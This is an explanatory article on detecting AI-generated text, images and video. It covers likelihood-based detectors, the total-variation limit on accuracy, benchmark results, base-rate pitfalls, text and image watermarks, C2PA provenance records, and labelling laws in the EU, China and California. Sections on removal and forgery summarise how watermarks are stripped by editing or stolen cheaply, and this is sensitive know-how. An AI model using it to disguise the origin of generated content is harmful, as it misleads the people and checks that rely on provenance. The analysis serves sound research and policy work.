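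A detector can use likelihood to identify generated text. A language model mostly picks tokens that it assigns a high probability, so generated text tends to have a higher likelihood under a similar model than human writing does. The simplest detector flags any text whose average log-likelihood is high. DetectGPT, from 2023, makes small changes to the text and checks whether the likelihood falls, because generated text tends to lie near a local peak in likelihood.

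A strange subject lowers the likelihood even of generated text. Detectors such as Binoculars correct for this with two language models, for example Falcon-7B before and after post-training. They calculate

score = loss on the text's actual tokens / expected loss if the second model had chosen the tokens

and flag texts with a low score. Suppose a generated story about a beekeeper on a submarine has a loss of 2.7 nats per token, while the second model's choices would have averaged 3.3. The score is 0.82. A human-written weather report has a loss of 2.4 against an expected 2.0, so its score is 1.2. Plain likelihood would rank the weather report as the more suspicious of the two, and the ratio corrects this.

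The ratio does not solve every problem with likelihood. A detector may still flag a famous passage that a person wrote centuries ago, because the models have memorised it and can predict it extremely well.

### The limit set by overlap

A detector with a fixed threshold divides all possible items into those it flags and those it passes. No event, including "the detector flags this item", can differ in probability between generated and real items by more than the total variation distance (TV). Therefore

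share of generated items flagged − share of real items flagged ≤ TV

With equal numbers of real and generated items, no detector's accuracy can exceed 1/2 + TV/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the real and generated distributions. The ideal detector reaches this limit by flagging every item that the generator is more likely to produce than the real source is. Nobody can build that detector for real photographs or human writing, because nobody knows their distributions.

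Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived the matching limit on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of generated items flagged against the false positive rate. The inequality above means the curve's height is at most the false positive rate plus TV, and it is also at most 1. The formula gives the area under the lower of these two limits.

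| TV | Best possible accuracy | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.595 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.875 |
| 0.89 | 94.5% | 0.994 |

The last row gives the minimum needed for a detector to catch 90 per cent of generated texts while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of human ones. Even if the two distributions overlap by only 11 per cent, no detector can do better than this.

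Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection will become harder because better models imitate human text more closely. They trained small networks on artificial text for which they could calculate the total variation distance (TV) exactly, and the larger ones came closer to the data. Their TV estimates for GPT-2 also fell as model size increased, though they acknowledge that estimating the true TV from a finite number of texts is extremely difficult.

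This evidence concerns models trained only to imitate their data. Commercial chatbots can be easier to recognise than models that only predict text, because post-training makes their output less varied.

The inequality also lets us measure how far generators are from the limit. If a detector flags 96 per cent of generated texts and almost no human ones, TV is at least about 0.96 for that material. A poor detector gives only a weak lower bound: in 2023 OpenAI's text detector caught 26 per cent of generated texts and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human ones, which showed only that TV was at least 0.17. OpenAI withdrew the detector that July because of its low accuracy. Later detectors have done far better on newer models, so the poor result mostly reflected a weak detector.

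### A hundred posts instead of one

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that investigators often have more than one item. Someone who suspects that a program runs a social media account can examine all the account's posts. If a detector judges each post with 55 per cent accuracy, the best possible at a TV of 0.1, a majority vote is right about 84 per cent of the time over 100 independent posts and about 99.9 per cent of the time over 1,000. As long as the two distributions differ at all, enough independent items will reveal the source. The number needed is proportional to 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples it.

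The result assumes that all the posts come from one source, either a person or a model, so it does not apply to an account whose owner writes some posts and generates others. The posts must also be independent, and the detector must usually be right about this particular source. If a detector wrongly flags 60 per cent of one person's posts because that person writes in a plain, formulaic way, a majority vote over 100 posts would misclassify the person as a machine about 98 per cent of the time.

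Courts and teachers often have only one photograph or essay to judge, but each passage in a longer text adds evidence. Suppose human and generated passages of 50 words differ by a d′ of 0.5, using the same measure as for human viewers. A detector's AUROC is then 0.64. Ten independent passages together have a d′ of about 1.6 and an AUROC of 0.87. A two-line message is therefore harder to classify than an essay, however good the detector is.

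### Pictures from unfamiliar generators

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, tested 16 published detection methods without retraining them, which is how most users would run them. They drew balanced samples from 12 data sets containing 2.6 million pictures from 291 generators. The best method, Community-Forensics, was right 75.0 per cent of the time on average according to the paper's summary, although one of its tables gives 78.0. The worst was right 37.5 per cent of the time.

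| Generator | Average share of its pictures detected |
|---|---|
| ProGAN | 87% |
| StyleGAN2 | 82% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 73% |
| Midjourney v7 | 24% |
| Flux Dev | 21% |
| Firefly v4 | 18% |

The detectors averaged 18 to 30 per cent on new commercial generators, but they may also have called most real pictures real, so these averages do not mean that they were worse than guessing. Some of the methods ranked pictures well but used a badly placed threshold, which Ren and colleagues deliberately left at its standard value.

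Training data mattered more than network design. Three versions of a detector called AIDE all scored above 98 per cent on one older collection of pictures. On a collection from 46 generators, the version trained on a varied set of generators scored about 54 per cent, and the version trained only on ProGAN scored about 5 per cent. Rankings also varied between collections, and one method, SAFE, scored from 3.2 to 99.8 per cent. A published score is therefore useful only if the test pictures resemble those the user will encounter.

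Ren and colleagues describe detection as falling behind generation. Average detection fell from about 79 per cent for generators released in 2020 and 2021 to 38 per cent for those from 2024. But a few detectors were still almost perfect on some recent generators, so software could still distinguish those generators' pictures from photographs. The study left out commercial detectors, which their owners can update whenever a new generator appears.

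### Crisis videos and the effect of sharing

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces RA-Bench, a test built from 1,830 real clips of events such as wars and disasters. Nine generators received the first frame of each clip and a description, and produced 16,056 fake videos continuing from that frame. This imitates someone turning a real news photograph into a false video.

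Seven conventional detectors had AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.99 on earlier tests. On RA-Bench, their average AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.57, depending on the generator. At a 5 per cent false positive rate, they caught about 3 to 8 per cent of the fakes, roughly as many as random flagging would catch. General-purpose AI models did little better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of ten, was about 63 per cent accurate with real and fake clips weighted equally, and GPT-5.5 classified almost every clip as real.

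Some detectors usually rated generated clips as more likely to be genuine than genuine ones. When the generator Wan 2.2 worked from a description alone, two detectors had an AUROC of only 0.16, where guessing would give 0.5. Their scores reflected a difference between the two kinds of clip, but in the wrong direction, like the judgements of participants in Jones and Bergen's chat experiment. A user could not reliably correct this by reversing the scores without labelled examples, because the same detectors were much closer to guessing on other clips.

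Another detector, Skyra, relied partly on timestamps. It receives 16 frames from a clip with the time of each. When Wan 2.2 made all its clips about five seconds long, one version of Skyra detected 96 per cent of them, compared with 34 per cent when their lengths varied. When Liang and colleagues replaced the times with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, Skyra's average accuracy over the nine generators fell from 68.5 to 54.4 per cent. Skyra probably learned to use the times because, in its training data, ending at exactly five seconds was correlated with whether a clip was real or fake.

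Platforms also compress and shrink videos as they spread. Liang and colleagues simulated this on both real and fake clips. The table shows the average for Skyra and BusterX++, the two AI models specially trained to detect fakes, across five configurations.

| Version of the clips | Fakes caught |
|---|---|
| Standard files | 46.0% |
| Re-encoded | 29.9% |
| Re-encoded, with a news badge added | 14.0% |
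| Re-encoded at half the resolution | 7.9% |
| All of these, at eight frames a second | 1.4% |

Compression discards fine detail that viewers will not notice, and that detail contains many traces of generation. Applying the same processing to real and generated items can reduce the total variation distance between them but never increase it. The news badge, by contrast, hides very little of the scene, so the fall from 29.9 to 14.0 per cent is mainly due to a weakness in the detectors.

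Material collected from social media has already lost much of this detail. In the political deepfake study by Lin and colleagues, further compression and blurring changed most detectors' AUROC by less than a tenth. The best academic or government detector reached an AUROC of only 0.75 on images and 0.74 on videos. Commercial tools did better on images, and Reality Defender was right 93.5 per cent of the time.

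That accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because about 86 per cent of the images were fake. Calling everything fake would have been more accurate than five of the nine commercial image tools and all three video tools. The published rates imply that Reality Defender wrongly flagged 4 of the 32 real images, or 12.5 per cent. With so few real images, its true rate of false alarms could be much lower or higher. These images were also harder than average, because people had already accused some of them of being fake.

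GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.97 on the images and 0.85 on the videos. Lin and colleagues suggest that paid chatbots benefit from looking up current information online. Journalists or other outsiders had already checked every item, so a chatbot could sometimes find the answer in a published article. Searching is useful for old fakes but would not help with one posted an hour ago.

### Simple probes that rival specialised detectors

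In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked whether high benchmark scores show any special skill at detecting fakes. They took general-purpose networks trained to represent video, images or speech, left them unchanged, and trained a linear probe on top of each. The probe only computes a weighted sum of the network's features.

On a video benchmark with 31 generators, the best probe averaged an AUROC of 0.885, compared with 0.898 for the best specialised detector. The probe had seen fakes from only one of those generators in training. On face videos, which the image network judged frame by frame, the figures were 0.797 and 0.83. On an older speech test, the probe's error rate was 4.8 per cent, compared with 4.0 per cent for the best single system.

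Pagon and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks largely measure a general understanding of images or sound. Elaborate detectors score only slightly better than a simple one on these tests, so a high score is weak evidence that they have learned lasting signs of forgery. Like other detectors, the probe also did worse on some generators than on others, with an AUROC ranging from 0.63 for Wan to 1.00 for the generator it was trained on.

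Fréchet distance partly explained which generators were hard to detect. The probe did best when a generator's output was closer to the fakes in the probe's training data than to the real items. Bringing generated features closer to real ones therefore tends to improve the quality score and make this kind of detector less accurate.

### Text: few false accusations, more misses

Recent results for text are much better. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested the detector Pangram on 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts. Pangram wrongly flagged one, a false positive rate of 0.02 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval extending to 0.11 per cent. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and its competitor GPTZero both classified 200 human and 200 generated texts without error, although 200 human texts are too few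 to rule out a false positive rate of up to 1.5 per cent.

General-purpose models can now detect generated text too. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports false positive rates near zero on 9,687 human documents, though the rate rises on newer text. Pangram 4.1 averaged 97.5 per cent across the three kinds of text it was scored on. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with OpenAI's model Sol and $376 with Pangram. Pangram's price per word implies that the documents averaged about 750 words, so the results do not show how well these systems would do on a short comment. OpenAI warned in 2023 that its detector was very unreliable below 1,000 characters.

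Detectors still miss a lot of generated text. In the test on abstracts, how often Pangram labelled AI-rewritten texts fully human depended strongly on which version of a language model had rewritten them. A detector bought by a school or journal may therefore become less accurate when a new model comes out, without any sign to the buyer that this has happened. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that deliberately altering generated text also makes detectors less accurate.

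Two good detectors can give different results on ordinary material. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as generated and 500 it had labelled as human. GPTZero gave the same label to 490 of the human articles but only 392 of the generated ones. If Pangram was right about the other 108, GPTZero missed more than a fifth of the generated articles, and if GPTZero was right, more than a fifth of Pangram's "generated" labels were false. Pangram's record on human texts makes the first explanation more plausible, but nobody knows which articles were generated.

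Detectors have more trouble with texts of mixed authorship than with fully human or fully generated ones. Both companies offer a label for mixed texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on essays from before ChatGPT's release. False positives were very rare for the "AI" label but much more common when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels. For GPTZero, counting those and accepting less confident verdicts raised the rate about tenfold. Many institutions allow AI for polishing but forbid it for writing, so they need the distinction that detectors make least reliably. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews* argues that such a rule is currently unenforceable.

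A detector with a low average error rate can also have a high error rate for one group. In 2023 a Stanford team led by James Zou tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English language exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 per cent of these essays as generated, but only a few of those by American schoolchildren. The non-native speakers used a narrower vocabulary, which gave their essays a higher likelihood.

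Many of those detectors relied on likelihood, and current classifiers may have largely solved the problem, but a low overall false positive rate can't establish that. If one essay in 20 comes from a non-native writer, and a detector wrongly flags 2 per cent of these and none of the others, its overall false positive rate is only 0.1 per cent. Unfamiliar kinds of text can cause similar errors. Visokay and colleagues, for example, found many false alarms on bilingual web pages.

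### Why most flagged items can be real

Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of generated items and wrongly flags 5 per cent of real ones. If 1 per cent of 10,000 items are generated, the detector flags 95 of those 100 items, but also 495 of the 9,900 real ones. Only 95 of the 590 flagged items, or 16 per cent, are generated.

A flag from the same detector can therefore be strong evidence in one setting and nearly useless in another. The table gives the share of flagged items that are generated, for a detector that catches 95 per cent of generated items.

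| Share of all items that are generated | 5% false positives | 1% false positives | 0.02% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 83% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 98% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.98% |

Benchmarks often use similar numbers of real and generated items, as in the last row, but most users encounter a smaller share of generated items, closer to the top rows. When generated items are rare, lowering the false positive rate matters far more than catching a few more fakes.

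AUROC can hide this problem. *TalkingHeadBench* (Xiong, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on fake videos of people talking. One detector had an AUROC of 0.99 on clips from the generator AniPortrait, but caught only 6 per cent of them at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Such figures are imprecise, because even the full set of 2,312 real videos allows only two false alarms at that rate. Still, an AUROC near 1 does not show that a detector is safe to use where false alarms cause serious harm.

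### Courts, schools and platforms

A court has to decide about a single item, and how likely that item was to be fake before any test depends on the other evidence. Tan and colleagues showed four AI models 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in disputes, such as damaged cars and spoiled food, along with 1,200 generated versions. The models never called a real photograph fake, but they caught only 5.9 per cent of the pictures from Gemini 3 Pro's image generator. A flag from such a model is therefore strong evidence that a picture is fake, but the lack of a flag is almost no evidence that it is real. If one photograph in ten came from that generator, the chance that an unflagged one was fake would still be about 9.5 per cent.

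A second AI model would add little, because the four models tended to make the same mistakes. Human errors were largely unrelated to the models' errors, so Tan and colleagues recommend combining trained human reviewers with software. A party that relies on a detector should also have to show how the detector performs on similar material, including compressed copies.

False accusations accumulate when a school checks many essays. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, a student who honestly writes 40 essays has a 33 per cent chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. At 0.02 per cent, the chance is 0.8 per cent, but a university that checks 100,000 honest essays would still falsely flag about 20 of them. If the errors depend on a student's writing style, the same few students will be accused repeatedly, and a teacher may mistake the repetition for proof. A flag is a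 good reason to look at drafts or ask the student about the essay, but it cannot by itself justify a penalty.

Platforms check so many items that even a small error rate produces many mistakes. If users upload ten million videos a day and 1 per cent are generated, the detector in the worked example would flag nearly 500,000 real videos daily. A platform could not justify removing every flagged video, but it could use the detector's scores to choose which ones people review first. Unlike a viewer, a platform can also test the uploaded file before compressing it and combine evidence from many posts by the same account. Neither helps much when a new account uploads a copy that other services have already compressed.

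## Can generated content be marked at its source?

Detectors rely on traces that generators leave by accident, and better generators may leave fewer of them. A company that runs a model can instead mark its output by hiding a watermark in the content, attaching a signed provenance record to the file, or both.

Total variation distance limits how well a detector can identify generated content from the content alone. This limit does not apply to watermark detection, because the checker also has a secret key. In a well-designed scheme, marked text looks like ordinary output to anyone without the key, but it matches the key far more closely than chance would explain.

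### Counting favoured words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a simple scheme in which software slightly raises the model's scores for part of the vocabulary, for example half, before the model picks each word (strictly, each token). The software selects these words using the key and the preceding text, so the selection changes at every step and no word is favoured throughout.

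People who don't know the key use favoured words about half the time. A text of T words therefore contains about T/2 of them, with a standard deviation of √(T/4). *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general form of the test, which for this case is

z = (favoured words − T/2) / √(T/4)

Unmarked text of 200 words has about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of 7.1. A text with 130 is 4.2 standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance in about one in 70,000 unmarked texts.

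The signal is much stronger in longer texts. If 65 per cent of the words are favoured, as in this example, z is 2.1 for 50 words, 4.2 for 200 and 8.5 for 800. The signal also depends on how often the model has a real choice of words. If it has one at only a third as many steps, the favoured share drops from 65 to 55 per cent, and the text must be nine times as long to give the same z. Pushing the model harder towards favoured words strengthens the signal but can make the text worse.

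### SynthID-Text's tournament

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's SynthID-Text, which largely avoids that drawback by changing only how the software makes its random choices. Suppose a model gives "grey" and "overcast" equal probability as the next word. The software draws two candidates from the model's probabilities. It then uses the key and the previous four tokens to assign each candidate a value of 0 or 1, and picks the one with the higher value, breaking ties at random.

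If "grey" has the value 1 and "overcast" 0, "grey" is chosen 75 per cent of the time, because "overcast" is chosen only when both draws produce it. The values may be reversed in another context, so over many contexts each word still appears half the time. But the chosen words have an average value of 0.625, compared with 0.5 in text written without the key. A detector calculates this average. If the model gives one word a 99 per cent probability, the two draws rarely differ and the average rises only to 0.505.

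The real system uses more candidates and several rounds, with new values in each round. Dathathri and colleagues note that the watermark can be weaker in larger models, because they tend to be more certain of their words, and that mode collapse after post-training can also weaken it.

To test whether the watermark affected quality, Google sent a random share of Gemini users' requests to a watermarked model and compared about 20 million marked and unmarked responses. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01 and 0.02 per cent, well within the range of chance. Raters who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side also saw no significant difference. Google then adopted the watermark in Gemini. However, these tests judged responses one at a time, so they could not detect that the chosen configuration makes different responses to the same request somewhat more alike.

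### What a match is worth

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would carry a version of the SynthID-Text watermark. By December, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, it had extended the watermark to many older models, although some may not carry it reliably when developers change the sampling settings. OpenAI introduced its own text watermark, textGrain, as an option for developers and began applying it to its products in the EU.

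A watermark match means that the model probably processed the text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) acknowledges that the watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the watermark even if a person wrote the original. Text that Claude only lightly proofread may contain too few of its words for the watermark to be detected.

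Code is hard to watermark because many tokens have only one correct value. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models. On prose, the watermark affected quality no more than changing the random seed did. On code, it lowered correctness by three points for one model and by too little to measure for the other. Detection on code stayed close to chance.

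The false positive rate can also be much higher than a provider advertises. The usual guarantee is an average over all possible keys, but a provider uses one key for everything. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 90 per cent of keys never flag human text and the other 10 per cent flag a tenth of it. The average rate is 1 per cent, but a provider that draws one of the bad keys has a rate of 10 per cent.

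SynthID's detector has a different weakness. Its threshold is set using a sample of unmarked text, so it may be wrong for other kinds of text. Dao and colleagues found that on Python code the detector exceeded its target false-positive rate with every key they tried. In the worst cases across text and images, an advertised false-positive rate of 1 per cent was actually more than 40 per cent. They had to reconstruct OpenAI's detector from a technical report and infer which version Google uses, so the companies' own error rates may differ.

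For watermarks whose guarantee holds on average over keys, a stricter threshold solves the problem. Suppose the average false positive rate is at most 0.0025 per cent. Then at most 0.5 per cent of keys can have a rate above 0.5 per cent, since otherwise the average would be higher. The risk of drawing one of these keys and the risk of a false alarm with any other key add up to at most 1 per cent. The text with 130 favoured words would exceed even this stricter threshold. The correction does not work for SynthID's detector, because its guarantee depends on the sample of text.

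Outsiders can check little of this. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key. Ten versions of a published test detected no watermark in a model that Anthropic says is marked. A redesigned test found a pattern in that model but not in two unmarked relatives. One of those relatives showed a similar pattern after Anthropic began marking it. However, the result was inconclusive because the model's refusals to answer broke the rules of the planned test, and an unmarked open model showed a shift of the same size.

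Anthropic says its watermark cannot identify users. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could trace texts by giving each customer a different key, and that no outside test could detect this. They call for independent audits of how companies manage their keys. Anthropic currently offers its text detector only to eligible organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to some businesses.

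### Pictures, sound and video

Image watermarks usually rely on two neural networks. An encoder makes tiny changes throughout the finished picture, and a decoder checks for them. *SynthID-Image* (2025) explains that this design works with any image generator because the encoder needs only the finished picture as input. For video, the encoder can mark the frames, and a decoder can combine evidence from many of them.

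Many such systems hide a string of bits in the picture. With a 48-bit string, a decoder could accept any picture in which at least 41 bits match. An unmarked picture that gave random bits would pass about once in three million times, so the system can tolerate seven damaged bits and still rarely raise a false alarm. But real unmarked pictures do not always give random bits, which is why Dao and colleagues found many false alarms when one system, Stable Signature, was tested on screenshots of web pages.

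In published results, these watermarks hold up impressively well against ordinary handling. Meta reported in 2023 that Stable Signature still identified over 90 per cent of images after cropping had removed nine tenths of each one. Google's system had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. OpenAI adopted it for images in May 2026 and for audio in July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

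### Removal and forgery

Editing weakens a text watermark quickly. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's watermark is detected in about 80 per cent of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1 per cent, but in only 17 per cent after someone changes a quarter of the words. Changing a word removes its signal and can also disrupt the signal in later words, because each word's signal depends on the text before it. If it depends on the four preceding tokens, randomly changing a quarter of the tokens leaves only 0.75⁵, or 24 per cent, of positions intact.

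Watermarks survive paraphrasing better in long texts. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* found that a watermark was still detectable after thorough human paraphrasing once the detector had seen 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. People who paraphrase tend to keep some of the original phrases, and these still carry the watermark.

Deliberate attacks remove watermarks more effectively than ordinary editing does. In a contest at the NeurIPS 2024 conference, the winning team removed about 95 per cent of image watermarks with little visible damage. Forgery may be worse than removal for anyone who relies on detecting a watermark, because it can make an innocent person's text appear generated or attribute harmful text to a company that didn't produce it. Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev showed in *Watermark Stealing in Large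 Language Models* (2024) that an attacker could forge or remove several text watermarks more than 80 per cent of the time for under $50.

Whether a watermark survives a determined attacker depends on what the attacker can do. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues proved that no strong watermark can survive if the attacker can recognise a good output and make enough small changes that preserve its quality. Christ, Gunn and colleagues proved that their own watermark cannot be removed under assumptions that limit what the attacker knows. The proofs are compatible because they assume different attackers. The attacker in the first proof seems more realistic for text, since models that can judge and rewrite a passage are widely available.

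*Is Text Watermarking a lost cause?* argues that making a watermark harder to remove also makes it much less efficient. A robust detector must accept many altered versions of each marked text. More unmarked texts then match by chance, so detection requires a longer passage to reach the same confidence.

A watermark is poor protection against a skilled forger, but it can identify most content that nobody has tried to disguise. The risk that someone will remove it therefore matters less to a company that wants to keep its own output out of future training data, or to a teacher checking unedited homework.

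### Signed records

A provenance record can hold more information than a watermark. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, and its records are called Content Credentials. A record may list the program or camera that produced a file, the time it was produced, and any later edits. It also contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the content. The company that makes the program or device typically signs the record with a private key, and a certificate links that key to the company.

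Anyone can check the signature. If it is valid, the key holder signed these statements about this content, and neither the statements nor the content has changed since. A valid signature does not show that the statements are true, and true statements can also mislead. For example, a camera can sign a photograph of a screen displaying a generated picture, and the record will correctly list a camera as the source of the photograph.

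OpenAI notes that uploading, resizing or taking a screenshot can remove the record, so a missing record proves almost nothing about where the content came from. The company therefore also uses a watermark, which may survive when the record does not. If its public checking tool finds neither, the result is inconclusive.

### What platforms showed

A record helps viewers only if platforms keep it or act on it. In a test described in a Washington Post article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, reporters posted a video made with OpenAI's Sora on eight platforms. None kept the Content Credentials or let users see them, and only YouTube gave any indication of the video's origin.

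Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 generated images and videos on five platforms in 2025. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own tools. Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 items and found that labelling had improved on every platform except Instagram.

| Platform | Generated items labelled, March 2026 |
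|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about 33% |
| Instagram | 14% |

The test was easy because these items came from large companies' tools and nobody had tried to hide their origin. Some failures came from incompatible signals. Meta's image generator used a different metadata field from the C2PA record. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, reports that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not recognise some of the generator's images. Such problems are much easier to fix than a detector's errors, because the platform only has to read an existing label.

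### The law in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text in machine-readable form. It took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, giving systems already on the market extra time to comply. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives their deadline as 2 December, so the duty now covers them too. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes that marking was the only one of the Act's transparency duties to be delayed.

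Those other duties include telling viewers when content is a deepfake. Organisations that publish generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must also disclose that it was generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

The code of practice is voluntary and adds no duties beyond those in the Act, but signing it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. About 190 organisations had signed by August, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, according to Nemecek and colleagues. According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), the code's first draft proposed combining several marking techniques on the grounds that no single one was sufficient.

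China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have applied since September 2025, and California's AI Transparency Act since August 2026.

| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden marks | Audio, images, video and text | Metadata in generated files | Audio, images and video |
| Visible labels | Deepfakes and some text on public matters | Content that could mislead the public | Providers must offer users the option |
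| Platforms | No separate duty in Article 50 | Must check for marks and label content | Must show provenance data from January 2027 |

China also bans people from maliciously removing or forging labels. Its platforms must label content as suspected to be generated if they find traces of generation but no metadata, so they may mislabel real posts when their detectors make mistakes. California's marking rules apply to providers with more than a million monthly users. From 2028, the state will also require camera and phone makers to offer provenance records for what their devices capture.

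These laws work mainly through companies that run popular services. If software adds a watermark during generation, anyone running an open-weight model can remove that step. Christ and colleagues put the signal in the model's parameters, so it remains when other people run the model, but a forger could choose a model without it. A state propaganda agency or a site that makes fake nudes from photographs has little reason to mark anything. Marking also does little about the harm from fake intimate images. Grok's pictures were harmful even though they were openly AI-generated.

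### What labels do to belief

Labelling some content can make people trust unlabelled content more. Gordon Pennycook, Adam Bear and colleagues tested this in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) with warnings on false news headlines. Participants who saw no warnings would have shared 29.8 per cent of the false headlines. When some of the false headlines carried warnings, participants would have shared 16.1 per cent of those, but 36.2 per cent of the false headlines without warnings. The warnings came from fact-checkers, so the effect may differ in size for AI labels, but viewers could similarly infer that content without an AI label is genuine.

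That inference would be a mistake on most platforms. Suppose one picture in ten is generated and a platform labels 14 per cent of those, as Instagram did in the 2026 audit. The chance that an unlabelled picture is generated falls only from 10 to 8.7 per cent. Even at LinkedIn's labelling rate, the chance is 3.5 per cent. A missing label offers no reassurance about pictures whose makers have removed the marks.

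Labels can also reduce trust in accurate content. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in Britain and the United States. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people less likely to believe or share it, even if it was true or a person had written it. Participants assumed that AI had done all the work. The effect was only about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false, but such labels would penalise an honest newspaper that used AI for a minor task.

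Labelling content as AI-generated sometimes does little to reduce its influence. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. It moved their opinions by almost ten percentage points on average, and telling them that AI had written it made no significant difference. This is reasonable if the argument is good, because its quality doesn't depend on who wrote it. More worryingly, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky found that many viewers of a fake video of a person confessing to wrongdoing were influenced by the confession despite a warning that the video was fake, including some who believed the warning.

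An "AI-generated" label describes how something was made, but people may wrongly read it as a judgment about whether it is true. On a faked news photograph, a more specific label such as "This event did not happen" would be more useful than "made with AI", but a platform cannot determine that from a watermark, so someone has to check whether the event happened.

### Proving that a recording is real

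The alternative is to authenticate real recordings. Marking generated content fails when a forger refuses to cooperate, but a photographer who wants to be believed has a reason to keep a signed record. To fake that record, a forger would have to steal a signing key or trick a device into signing. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, attach a C2PA record to photographs by default, and several camera makers offer similar features.

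But the devices have to be secure. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its service and revoked its certificates after a photographer showed that one of its cameras could attach a valid record to an AI-generated picture. Editing software and publishers also have to preserve the record, and the platform audits suggest that they will often fail to. A newspaper or court can avoid this loss by asking for the original file.

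Authentication is most useful where people can plan for it, as in news photography, insurance claims and police cameras. It cannot help with older recordings, and a witness may need to remove the signed record if it reveals when and where they were filming. If signed photographs become normal, people may treat unsigned ones as suspect, which would increase the liar's dividend. A genuine recording of a crime, filmed on an old phone, would then be easier to dismiss.
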